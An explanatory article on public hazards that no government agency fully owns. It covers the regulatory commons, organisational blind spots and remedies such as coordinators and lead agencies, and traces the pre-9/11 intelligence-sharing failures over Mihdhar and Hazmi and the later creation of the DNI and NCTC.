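# Historical hazards that fell between agency mandates and how ownership was later assigned

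## What it means for a hazard to have no owner

Governments divide their work among public bodies, each with its own legal duties, powers and budget. A hazard has no owner when none of these bodies has both the job of dealing with it and the means. The best-known American case is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate the attacks, found that intelligence agencies were watching for foreign threats to American interests abroad, while domestic agencies were waiting for signs of a threat from people already settled in the country. It found that no one was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

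Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, a survey of research on how legislatures structure public bodies, notes that scholars have written a good deal about overlap, where two bodies hold authority over the same field, and relatively little about fields where neither does. Auditors also focus more on overlap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, must report every year on programmes with duplicate aims. Of the 38 new topics in GAO's *2026 Annual Report*, 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation (more than one agency working on part of the same broad need), and the other 21 concern ways to save money or raise revenue. Auditors can add up the cost of duplicate programmes, but they have no spending to start from when nobody works on a hazard.

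### Where mandates come from, and why they have edges

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law or order gives a public body. In the United States, most mandates start with a statute in which Congress creates an agency, lists its tasks and grants it powers, such as writing binding rules, inspecting premises or imposing fines. (Americans use "agency" loosely for almost any federal body, from a large department to a small commission.) The president can add to a mandate by executive order, a written command to the executive branch. An order can rearrange who does what inside the government, but it cannot by itself give an agency legal power over private firms that Congress has not granted. Agencies also need money to carry out their duties, and Congress votes on that money each year.

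Britain has a similar system with different names. Ministers run the departments and answer to Parliament, and the prime minister can move tasks from one department to another. Regulators mostly operate at arm's length from ministers, and an Act of Parliament sets out their powers. The Treasury, the finance ministry, controls spending.

A mandate has to be defined by a subject, a place or a type of firm, so its coverage has limits. Franklin Roosevelt joked in 1928 that Washington kept brown bears under the Department of the Interior and black bears under Agriculture, and that when a black bear fell in love with a brown one, nobody knew which department should have the cubs.

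Governments accept boundaries between agencies because they want the benefits of specialisation. Peters (2018) points out in *The challenge of policy coordination* that a ministry of health or transport exists to gather experts around one set of problems, and that specialisation and coordination are both valuable but conflict. Divided mandates are therefore common. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found them in virtually every area of American regulation, from border security to food safety to finance.

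Some edges are also vague, and an agency near a vague edge can step back from it as easily as forward. Gersen gives two examples. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, a position the Supreme Court rejected in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration maintained for years that it had none over tobacco, later claimed the opposite, lost in the Supreme Court, and got the authority from Congress only in 2009. A problem that every agency could take up and none wants is an underlap. (Gersen uses the word more narrowly, for a field over which Congress has given authority to neither of two agencies.)

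### The four parts of ownership

A body owns a hazard if it has a duty to monitor the hazard, the authority to act on it, the resources to do so, and accountability for failure. A hazard has no owner when no single body meets all four conditions. This is a working test for comparing cases across countries and decades, and it has no legal standing.

The duty to watch matters because it requires someone to look even when nothing has gone wrong yet, so saying nothing counts as a failure. Authority is the power to compel, whether by writing a rule, ordering a change or stopping an activity. Resources include money, staff, data and expertise. Accountability exists when a legislature, minister or court can tell who failed and do something about it.

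A body can hold one of these without the rest, and the American government around 2001 offers several examples. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, had the authority to order airlines to adopt new security procedures. It issued a few directives in the summer of 2001, but the 9/11 Commission found that none of them tightened security at checkpoints or on board. Nobody had told the domestic agencies what to do about the threat, and they had no plan of their own.

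*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising government, describes the reverse condition, in which a body has a job but lacks the powers to do it. The Terrorist Threat Integration Center, created in 2003 with staff from many agencies, had the main responsibility for analysing terrorist threats but no right to oversee or run operations against them. The Director of Central Intelligence answered for the performance of 15 intelligence agencies or parts of agencies, but outside the CIA he did not control their money, could not hire and fire most of their senior managers, and could not set common standards for staff or information systems. The National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president from the White House, was close to power but had little else to work with. Even after growing by half since the attacks, it was "not sized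 or funded to be an executive agency".

A hazard can have an owner even when several agencies work on it. The test is whether at least one of them has the whole job. Overlap can also make detection more reliable. If two agencies each miss one threat in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same threat only one time in a hundred. Gersen and Peters both discuss such redundancy as a deliberate choice, and Peters cites intelligence services, which keep several sources and sets of sensors to catch both real threats and false alarms. GAO also accepts that several agencies may belong in one field.

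Even that has possible drawbacks. The 9/11 Commission conceded that a single centre for counterterrorism might concentrate too much power. Peters adds that pooling information about citizens can threaten their privacy. Strict accountability can also obstruct joint work, he argues, because auditors want to trace every sum and legislators want to know which body to blame.

### Kinds of gap

Six kinds of gap recur in the historical cases, and one case often shows more than one of them.

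When responsibility for a hazard is split between agencies, each has only part of the information. Every agency may do its own job properly and still miss the danger, because seeing it requires combining the parts, and no agency has that job. The same problem can occur within a single department. GAO reported in February 2026 that the US Department of Health and Human Services had no formal mechanism for coordinating two key programmes for health emergencies, one that supports state and local health departments and one that supports hospitals and other care providers. The department had such mechanisms before 2020.

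Other activities fall outside every regulator's remit. Legislators tend to define a remit by a legal category, such as "bank" or "broadcaster", which leaves out activities that carry the same risks in a different legal form. Some firms fall outside by accident, while others practise regulatory arbitrage, arranging their structure or activities to come under the weakest available regulator or none. Shadow banking, which is bank-like lending by firms that are not banks, grew outside these legal categories.

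Sometimes several bodies share responsibility for a hazard. All of them have duties and some have powers, but none can settle a disagreement or order the others to act. GAO counted 13 federal agencies working against consumer scams and found no national strategy and no collaboration on data about how common scams are. During COVID-19, a senior American official reportedly said that no one was sure who was in charge, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy think tank. This second-hand remark from an unnamed official is weaker evidence than GAO's audit.

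An agency has a conflicted mandate when it must both promote an industry and police its safety. An official who delays a project to make it safer then falls short on the duty to promote the industry. Agencies with conflicted mandates oversaw American offshore drilling and nuclear power for decades.

Slow hazards that span many sectors pose a different problem. Hospitals, farms, drug companies and water authorities all contribute to antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. The harm builds up over decades, so no single event forces a government to decide who is responsible for it.

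Finally, a government can assign a hazard to a new owner while the staff, data, money or legal powers needed to handle it stay with the old one or never arrive. Because the hazard has an owner on paper, outsiders may assume the matter is settled. The main example is the job of warning civilian satellite operators about collisions, which the American government began moving from the Pentagon to the Department of Commerce in 2018.

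### Incompetence, capture and underfunding

Two more familiar failures, incompetence and regulatory capture, can look like a missing owner. Incompetence means that a body with the duty, powers and money to do the work does it badly, and better managers may be enough to fix it. Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to direct its own regulator, for example through lobbying or because officials expect to work in the industry later. Capture resembles a conflicted mandate, but a captured agency has drifted from its legal purpose, whereas officials under a conflicted mandate can end up promoting what they regulate even when they follow the law.

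Underfunding is harder to separate from the lack of an owner, because resources are part of the test for ownership. A regulator that has forty inspectors but needs sixty still owns the hazard, while a body with a duty but no staff or budget for it does not. For cases in between, it helps to ask whether the body could put new inspectors to work under its existing powers. If it could, the problem is funding, but if the inspectors would have no right to enter the premises, the problem is the mandate.

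A similar thought experiment works for all these failures. It keeps the laws the same and gives every agency competent, honest and properly funded staff. If still no agency would have dealt with the hazard, the fault lies in how the work was divided among them.

In real cases, it is rarely clear whether an agency lacked the authority to address a hazard or failed to use it. The aviation regulator left authority unused in 2001, and the 9/11 Commission observed that the Director of Central Intelligence had weak powers and often did not use even those. The Commission wrote that the quality of people matters more than the quality of the organisation chart. It still recommended a new chart, arguing that good people should not have to overcome bad structures.

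### Forms of remedy

Governments can give a hazard an owner in a fairly small number of ways, which differ mainly in how much legal power they transfer.

A coordinator is a single official personally responsible for the problem, who usually answers directly to the president or prime minister. Peters notes that these officials are popularly called "czars" and that they use the chief executive's political authority to press agencies. The agencies keep their own budgets and powers, so a coordinator who loses the chief executive's backing has little power left. The 9/11 Commission wanted the head of its proposed counterterrorism centre to have a say in senior appointments and the budget, to avoid creating another office with "great nominal authority and little real power".

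A coordinating council consists of the heads of several agencies and can usually recommend but not command. Congress chose coordination without hierarchy for American banking after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue that Congress failed to consider more overlap between regulators, which might have worked better because no financial institution could then choose to answer only to the weakest one.

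Under a lead-agency arrangement, the government puts an existing agency in charge of the hazard, and the other agencies keep their own responsibilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended this for scams, with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leading work on a national strategy. Unlike a coordinator, a lead agency has its own staff and powers, but it normally cannot give orders to its peers, and it has to divide its resources between the hazard and its older work.

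Agencies can also make commitments to each other without putting anyone in charge. ACUS recommended joint rulemaking, written agreements and requirements to consult. In a report for ACUS, Freeman and Rossi (2012) do not oppose all fragmentation, and they present such tools as ways to manage it where it causes trouble.

A president can often appoint a coordinator, convene a council or name a lead agency without new legislation. Creating, extending or splitting a regulator normally takes a statute, and statutes are hard to pass. By March 2026, agencies had fully carried out 74 percent of the 2,003 recommendations GAO had made to them since 2011, while Congress had fully acted on 43 percent of the 145 matters GAO had put to it. This is only a rough indication of the difficulty, because these items concern waste more than danger and Congress may get the harder questions.

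A new regulator can have all four parts of ownership in law from its first day, but it needs time to hire people, write rules and learn the industry. Extending an existing regulator's mandate to cover the hazard avoids some of that delay, because the regulator already has offices, lawyers and procedures. Britain's Parliament did this with online harms, which it assigned to Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting, telecommunications and post. However, managers at an extended regulator have to divide their attention between the new duty and the old ones.

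Splitting an agency separates the people who promote an industry from those who police it. This directly addresses a conflicted mandate, but it also creates a new boundary between two agencies that may still need each other's information. When agencies are merged instead, Peters observes, the components of the large new department may keep their own cultures, so the coordination problem moves inside the department. A merger can also create new boundaries with other agencies. After the 2001 attacks, the new Department of Homeland Security began requiring Americans travelling to Canada and Mexico to have passports but failed to inform the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them.

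## Why agencies leave some hazards unclaimed

A gap between mandates may begin as a drafting accident. It can last for decades because agencies with related mandates each have reasons not to take responsibility for the hazard, even when their staff know about it. Researchers disagree about how often officials knowingly decline such hazards and how often they fail to notice them.

### The regulatory commons

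In 2003 the American legal scholar William Buzbee described the "regulatory commons", a problem that many regulators could address but each has reason to leave to the others. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, which regulators neglect rather than overuse.

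The argument applies when several regulators have potential jurisdiction over a problem and their jurisdictions fit badly with the causes and effects of the harm. Farm pollution in the Mississippi is an example. Rain washes fertiliser off fields in the American Midwest, and the river carries it to the Gulf of Mexico, where it feeds algae whose decay uses up the oxygen that fish need. Louisiana bears much of the harm but cannot regulate farms in Iowa, and Iowa has little to gain from restricting its own farmers to protect Louisiana's fishing fleet. Separate federal bodies deal with farming, water quality and fisheries.

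Under these conditions, people who want action do not know whom to ask. Some petition a state, others a federal department or Congress, so each body hears only some of the complaints and underestimates the demand. An official who considers taking up the problem will see little political gain in it, because no regulator has a clear claim to the credit and the other regulators, whom the official cannot control, may make a new rule ineffective. Doing nothing carries little risk, because the public is unlikely to blame one regulator among many for the way things are. Buzbee also draws on behavioural economics to argue that officials will be especially reluctant to depart from the status quo when the harm and the authority to address it are both dispersed.

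A crisis temporarily changes these incentives. Buzbee expects long periods of neglect with occasional bursts of regulation, some of it strict, after an event alarms the public. These bursts can produce duplicate rules that still don't cover the whole problem. While the public is paying attention, every regulator with partial jurisdiction gains from visible action, but each can write rules only for its own part of the problem. A firm may then face three sets of requirements for one activity while other sources of the same harm remain unregulated.

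### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that any one of five agencies could prevent a harm worth 100, at a cost of 30. Society would gain 70 if one of them acted. The public cannot tell who did the work, however, and divides 100 units of credit equally among the five. An agency that acts pays 30 and receives 20, so it loses 10, and none of them acts. (The figures are purely illustrative. "Credit" stands for whatever officials value, such as reputation or a larger budget.)

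All five agencies would gain by sharing the cost, since each would pay 6 and receive 20. But no agency can make the others pay, and each would gain even more if the other four covered the whole cost.

If one agency gets all the credit, it receives 100 for a cost of 30, so it acts. Blame works the same way. Suppose prevention earns no credit, but the public will assign 100 units of blame if the harm occurs. If five agencies share the blame equally, each faces 20, and none will spend 30 to avoid that. A single agency facing all the blame will spend the 30.

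Reducing the number of agencies helps, though less than one might expect. With two agencies, each one's share of the credit is 50, which exceeds the cost of acting, 30, but each would rather the other acted. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. An agency that acts is certain of its share but bears the cost, while an agency that waits gets its share only if another agency acts. If the agencies decide separately and follow the same strategy, they settle where acting and waiting are equally attractive, which happens when the chance that no other agency acts equals the cost divided by the share.

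With two agencies, the chance that the other holds back is 30/50 (the cost divided by each agency's share), or 0.6, so each holds back 60 percent of the time and both hold back 36 percent of the time. With three agencies, the share is about 33 and the chance that both of the others hold back is 0.9. Each agency then holds back about 95 percent of the time, and nobody acts in about 85 percent of cases. With four or more, the share no longer covers the cost, so nobody ever acts.

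These results assume that a single agency can stop the whole harm. Buzbee's mismatch between jurisdictions and causes gives agencies even less reason to act. An agency with authority over only a fifth of the causes might prevent harm worth 20 at a cost of 30, so it would have no reason to act even if it got all the credit. Naming that agency the sole owner would expose it to blame for harm that it mostly cannot prevent. To change the agency's behaviour, the government would also have to give it authority over the other causes.

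### Biases inside organisations

The regulators in Buzbee's account understand the hazard and have reasons to avoid it. Other research examines how ordinary routines keep a hazard from getting serious attention. Bach and Wegrich's edited collection, *The blind spots of public bureaucracy and the politics of non-coordination* (2018), treats blind spots as one of several biases in what organisations notice. Their opening chapter, *Blind Spots, Biased Attention, and the Politics of Non-coordination*, attributes poor coordination to organisations pursuing their goals rationally with limited attention, rather than to pathology. With Martin Lodge of the London School of Economics, they summarised four biases in a magazine article, *De-biasing administrative behaviour?* (2018).

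Dividing work among units leads to selective perception. Units concentrate on their own priorities, and officials earn rewards for results in their own field, even if those results later cause trouble for another unit. A hazard on the border between two fields is therefore a low priority in both.

Bureaucratic politics includes disputes over territory, in which agencies may refuse to share information or deny responsibility. Bach, Wegrich and Lodge explain underlap, where no agency takes responsibility for a problem, by arguing that organisations seek survival, autonomy, stable resources and popularity, and are therefore unlikely to welcome unpopular work.

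A blind spot is a gap in attention that an organisation does not know it has. It often comes from the outlook of the organisation's dominant profession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators relied on financial institutions to manage their own risks and had little reason to question whether the institutions could or would do so.

An Achilles' heel is the characteristic weakness of a type of organisation. A flat organisation has trouble filtering proposals and reaching clear decisions. Information gets distorted on its way up a steep hierarchy, and group work suffers in a highly competitive organisation.

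Two Dutch scandals show several of these biases together. *Overlooking the obvious* (Van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) examines both, using official documents and the sworn testimony of ministers, officials and experts at parliamentary inquiries. In one, gas extraction caused earthquakes in the province of Groningen, and the inquiry counted 1,615. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had placed gas policy in units concerned with the energy market, which looked at new information mainly for its effect on gas revenue. A senior director told the inquiry that serving safety interests was not his task.

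Ministers told the inquiry that the mining inspectorate was responsible for safety. But the inspectorate depended on the gas company for data, was not the body formally responsible for signalling earthquake risk, and was excluded by the ministry from key discussions about raising production. After an earthquake in 2012, the head of the inspectorate advised the ministry to stop extraction as quickly and completely as possible. The minister commissioned more research, and extraction rose in 2013 and 2014. The inspectorate therefore had a duty to monitor the hazard but lacked the authority and resources to control it.

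In the other scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back their entire childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. The Ministry of Social Affairs wrote the rules, the tax authority carried them out, and the Ministry of Finance oversaw the tax authority from a distance. When tax officials raised concerns about the hardship, Social Affairs officials often classed the hardship as an implementation problem for the tax authority. The tax authority took the ministry's refusal to change course as the will of the legislature and kept reclaiming the money. Its concerns could enter the ministry only at the fourth level of the hierarchy, and they lost urgency at each layer.

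Van der Heijden and Kuipers chose cases in which inaction was easy to observe because they wanted to develop a theory. The cases show in detail how divided responsibility can prevent action, but not how often it does. They also concern harm caused by the government's own policies rather than by external hazards.

Bach, Wegrich and Lodge write that such gaps, which they call underlap, are "a much more common phenomenon than 'overlap'". The claim is plausible, but they present it as a finding without a count or sample to support it. A count would require an independent list of hazards to compare with what agencies actually do.

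The article suggests a different remedy for each bias: challenge panels and mixed professional teams for selective perception, joint units for bureaucratic politics, and formal procedures such as impact assessments for blind spots. It also warns that officials learn to satisfy procedures without changing what they do. For example, when departments had to scrap two or three regulations for each new one, officials found regulations to scrap that were already defunct. Lodge argues in his own chapter of the book that every form of organisation has blind spots. If he is right, a reorganisation can remove one blind spot but will create others.

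### Autonomy and turf

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies usually value autonomy, meaning undisputed control over a distinct task, more than size. This is one possible reason they leave some hazards unclaimed, despite their reputation for fighting to expand their territory. A new responsibility can bring rivals, hostile interest groups and work that the staff do not know how to do well. J. Edgar Hoover, who led the FBI for almost half a century, kept it out of narcotics enforcement, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents.

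Wilson also thought that agencies should look for tasks that no one else performs. Unowned hazards in a regulatory commons are less attractive than this advice suggests, because several other agencies usually have partial claims to them. An agency that takes up such a hazard has to negotiate with all of those agencies and gives up some of its autonomy.

An agency's attitude to cooperation also depends on what it expects to gain. *Regulatory co-ordination in the EU* (Heims, 2017) used documents and interviews with officials to compare food and maritime safety authorities in Britain and Germany. The food authorities in both countries favoured European coordination because it strengthened them against lower-level authorities at home. The maritime authorities in both countries opposed it because they saw a threat to their established position in the International Maritime Organization, the United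 Nations body for shipping. The split ran between sectors rather than countries, so national habits are an unlikely explanation.

Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, has often predicted too much regulation. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that heads of government bureaus try to maximise their budgets because their pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with the budget. On this view, an unclaimed hazard is an opportunity to expand, so several agencies should compete for it. Buzbee notes that political theories, legal doctrine and political rhetoric often assume widespread overregulation. He does not reject these theories, but argues that years of neglect can be compatible with the strict rules that follow a crisis.

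Whether an agency wants responsibility for a hazard depends largely on what comes with it. Niskanen's reasoning applies best when a new task brings money, popular support and visible results, while Wilson's and Buzbee's apply best when it brings conflict and shared credit but little funding. The same agency could therefore compete for responsibility for one hazard and avoid another, so counting how often agencies expand would not settle which theory is right.

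### Wicked problems

Some hazards are also hard to assign because people cannot agree on what the problem is. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) contrasted the "tame" problems that science handles well with the "wicked" problems of social policy. A wicked problem has no definitive description, and in a society with conflicting values, no solution to it is objectively correct. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, several of which make it hard to assign an owner.

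The most important reason is that the remedy for a problem depends on how people explain it. People may attribute street crime to too few police officers, too many guns or too few opportunities for the young, which would make it a problem for the police, the legislature or the schools respectively. A government has to settle on an explanation before it can name an owner, and each body has an incentive to favour one that gives the work to someone else. Wicked problems such as street crime are also symptoms of other problems, so an agency can nearly always argue that the real cause lies in another agency's field.

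Wicked problems also weaken accountability. Work on them is never finished and has no final test of success, so a legislature cannot easily tell whether the owner has failed. Planners cannot experiment safely, because each attempt has lasting consequences that they are responsible for. An official may therefore see more personal risk in a failed attempt than in leaving the problem alone.

Critics of the label "wicked problem" object that it can excuse inaction. An official who calls a problem wicked can easily explain why nobody has solved it, and can order another study instead of making a choice. A problem that can't be fully solved may still have useful partial remedies. Governments will never eliminate road deaths, for instance, but they can require seat belts.

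The Groningen case supports this criticism. The science was uncertain at first, and safety conflicted with revenue throughout, but by 2012 the inspectorate had identified a specific cause and recommended a specific response. Van der Heijden and Kuipers look beyond the complexity of problems and explain the inaction mainly by the goals and structure of the organisations involved. Even when a problem is wicked, a government can assign an agency to monitor it and report on the effects of partial measures.

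### The case for several partial owners

Dividing responsibility can also make government safer. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that reformers were wrong to treat all duplication as waste. Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding backups, and Landau saw the same principle in the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separate state and federal governments.

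Backups of this kind help only as far as the agencies' errors are independent. Suppose two agencies each miss one threat in ten, but half of each agency's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because they hire from the same profession. At least one threat in twenty will then get past both, and adding more agencies with the same blind spot cannot bring the rate below that. Close coordination can create the same weakness if agencies come to rely on the same data and assumptions.

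Camacho and Glicksman treat overlap and coordination as separate choices. Agencies can share authority yet work independently, or have separate authority yet coordinate closely. Before Congress reorganised American banking regulation in 2010, legislators and financial experts blamed overlap for wasted effort, inconsistent treatment of banks, and regulatory arbitrage that encouraged regulators to lower their standards. The coordination Congress then required does not provide the independent second check that Landau's argument relies on.

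Redundancy also requires that any one agency can do the whole job. When each agency controls a separate part of the hazard and all must act, adding agencies makes failure more likely. If five agencies each do their part nine times in ten, independently, all five will do so only 59 percent of the time. Landau's argument is therefore strongest for detecting threats, where a single warning may be enough, provided somebody has the duty and the power to respond to it.

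## The divide between intelligence and law enforcement before 9/11

Several U.S. agencies were watching for terrorists before September 2001, and they detected two of the future hijackers twenty months before the attacks. No official had both the duty and the power to follow that lead from one agency to the next. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign communications. The CIA gathered intelligence abroad and had no police powers at home. The FBI investigated crimes and pursued foreign spies and terrorists inside the country, but many of its staff believed the law forbade them to pass intelligence to colleagues working on criminal cases.

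### The wall

For many years the attorney general could approve surveillance of foreign agents in the United States without a court order. Congress ended this practice in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a special court to review requests for such surveillance. To get a FISA order, the government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, whereas an ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause of a crime.

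Because of this difference, a prosecutor without enough evidence for a criminal warrant might be tempted to ask intelligence agents to get a FISA order instead. The government therefore had to certify that "the purpose" of a search was to collect foreign intelligence, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*. Courts interpreted this to mean the "primary purpose". The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could be briefed on FISA information but could not direct or control its collection.

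The 9/11 Commission traced how this fairly narrow restriction grew. Prosecutors and the FBI relied on informal arrangements until 1994, when the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors many times during the investigation. The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took applications to the FISA court, feared that these consultations would lead a judge to find that the FBI had misused its FISA warrants, and that Ames might then escape conviction.

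In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures for contact between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors. They regulated how the two groups shared information but also required some sharing. A Commission staff statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Counter-Terrorism Was a ‘Backwater’* describes a duty to notify prosecutors when an intelligence investigation turned up certain facts.

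Officials then applied the procedures more strictly than Reno had written them. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review made itself the only channel to prosecutors, a role the procedures did not give it, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it could not control the flow of information. The procedures covered only sharing between agents and prosecutors, yet barriers also went up between intelligence agents and criminal agents, sometimes on the same squad. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Eventually many agents believed they could not give criminal investigators any intelligence, even if it had nothing to do with FISA. The NSA added to the confusion by marking its reports on Osama bin Laden with a requirement to get permission before passing them to criminal investigators.

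Three reviews, in 1999, 2000 and 2001, found that people routinely ignored the intent of the 1995 procedures. The incentives help explain why this continued. The 9/11 Commission pointed out that officials risked criminal, civil or disciplinary penalties for sharing information improperly but faced no punishment for failing to share it.

After the attacks, Congress relaxed the test so that foreign intelligence needed to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The FISA court still tried to keep the restrictions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the Justice Department appealed in 2002 and won easily. The review court held that the FISA court had mistaken the 1995 guidelines for procedures that the statute required.

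### The search for Mihdhar and Hazmi

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and intelligence officials suspected the men belonged to a terrorist cell. The NSA's own database had enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and nobody asked it to identify the men.

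In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. It knew he had an American visa but did not put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI. Mihdhar and his companions, including Nawaf al Hazmi, flew on to Bangkok, and the warning reached officials there too late for anyone to follow them. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit nevertheless told his superiors on 14 January that officials were still tracking the men. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles the next day. In March the CIA's Bangkok office sent a cable reporting Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the unit opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved to other work, and no one acted on the report.

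In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole*, an American warship in Yemen, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. Three months later a joint FBI-CIA informant identified Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. The identification connected Mihdhar to a leading suspect in the FBI's case. The CIA recorded it only in internal reports, which the FBI agent working with the informant could not see. The agent did not speak the informant's languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate during their meetings.

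On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Jane", took three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the *Cole* investigators in New York. She had found NSA reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting but believed that their markings barred her from describing them to agents working on a criminal case. A CIA analyst, "Dave", came with her. He knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. No one in New York asked him what he knew, and he later told the Commission's investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would speak up if he had anything to add. Mihdhar, who had left the United States a year earlier, received a new visa two days after the New York meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

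A CIA officer revived the lead by asking an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to reread the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood its importance. The immigration service reported the next day that Mihdhar was probably in the country, and both men went on the watchlist on 24 August.

Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar. She labelled it "routine", which gave the office thirty days to respond. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to join the search, but Jane told him that the wall excluded criminal agents. After consulting FBI lawyers, she repeated that only intelligence agents could take part. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone will die" because of such decisions.

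Jane appears to have misunderstood the rules. The Commission concluded that the *Cole* agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case, and that the NSA had already approved sharing its information with that agent. Instead, the FBI gave the search to a single intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and a hotel, and on 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

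The 9/11 Commission thought a larger search might have found the two men, who had used their real names in the United States, though investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. The FBI could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. The Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) is more doubtful about the earlier chances. Watchlisting alone would probably not have stopped the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country.

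The misunderstood legal rules affected what Jane told the *Cole* agents in June and whom she allowed to search in August. They do not explain why the CIA failed to watchlist Mihdhar in January 2000 or why nobody acted on the cable in March, so removing the wall would not have prevented those failures.

### Nobody in charge of the case

When the 9/11 Commission asked who had been responsible for managing the Kuala Lumpur case, the CIA's deputy director for operations said everyone involved had been responsible. He emphasised the role of the field offices, which headquarters was supposed to support. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct the operation. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

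The 9/11 Commission concluded that nobody was firmly in charge of a case like Mihdhar's. A case manager would have needed to draw intelligence from any agency, assign tasks at home and abroad, track progress and quickly take obstacles to someone who could remove them. The Commission also distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define it together from the start. The June meeting in New York was cooperation in this sense. The FBI wanted help identifying a *Cole* suspect, so the participants never discussed whether Mihdhar was coming to America.

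Orders from senior officials did not close the gap. In December 1998 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memorandum that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the NSA thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else because they believed they were already doing all they could.

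An urgent threat could temporarily overcome the divisions between agencies. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and an American customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks, the agencies shared information widely, even with local police and airport managers, although the laws and organisation chart had not changed. But the CIA lost track of Mihdhar in Bangkok in January 2000, just as its staff were recovering from the alert.

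### The Director of National Intelligence and the counterterrorism center

The Commission proposed a national intelligence director to manage all the intelligence agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to combine analysis with planning. Congress created both in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, but it gave them less power than the Commission had wanted.

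The Commission wanted Congress to appropriate the intelligence budget directly to the new director, who could then move money between agencies as priorities changed. Under the Act, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) draws up the main intelligence budget, but most of the money still passes through the Pentagon's appropriation. The Act let the DNI, with White House approval, move money out of any one agency if the total was less than $150 million a year and less than 5 percent of that agency's intelligence funds. Larger transfers needed the consent of the department concerned.

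The DNI also has only partial authority over personnel. The DNI recommends a CIA director to the president, and the defense secretary needs the DNI's agreement before recommending someone to lead the NSA or the agencies that handle satellites and imagery. The DNI cannot dismiss any of these officials. The DNI and the agencies' heads must agree on the procedures for transferring staff between agencies.

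The CIA kept its spies and covert operations, but its director now reported to the Director of National Intelligence. The Pentagon kept the NSA, the satellite and imagery agencies, and its own military intelligence programmes. Its allies in Congress also secured a clause protecting the legal responsibilities of department heads, which departments could cite against instructions they disliked.

President George W. Bush set up the NCTC by executive order in August 2004, and the Act later gave it a basis in law. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) describes it as the main body for analysing all terrorism intelligence except purely domestic matters, which stayed with the FBI. The NCTC also plans counterterrorism work across the government and can assign roles to other agencies in its plans, but it cannot direct the operations that follow, which the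 Commission had also wanted to leave to the agencies. However, the Act did not give the center's head the say over senior appointments that the Commission had wanted.

Since 2004, the NCTC has had a clear duty to watch for foreign terrorism, which is the first part of ownership. It has access to data from many agencies, but many of its staff are on loan. It can analyze and plan, but other bodies have the power to arrest a suspect, revoke a visa or launch a raid. Congress can hold its director accountable for a missed warning, but it would be less fair to blame the director when another agency fails to act on one.

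### The attempted bombing of December 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight approaching Detroit. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. A month earlier, his father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria about his son's extremism. American agencies also had separate intelligence about plans by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, where Abdulmutallab had trained.

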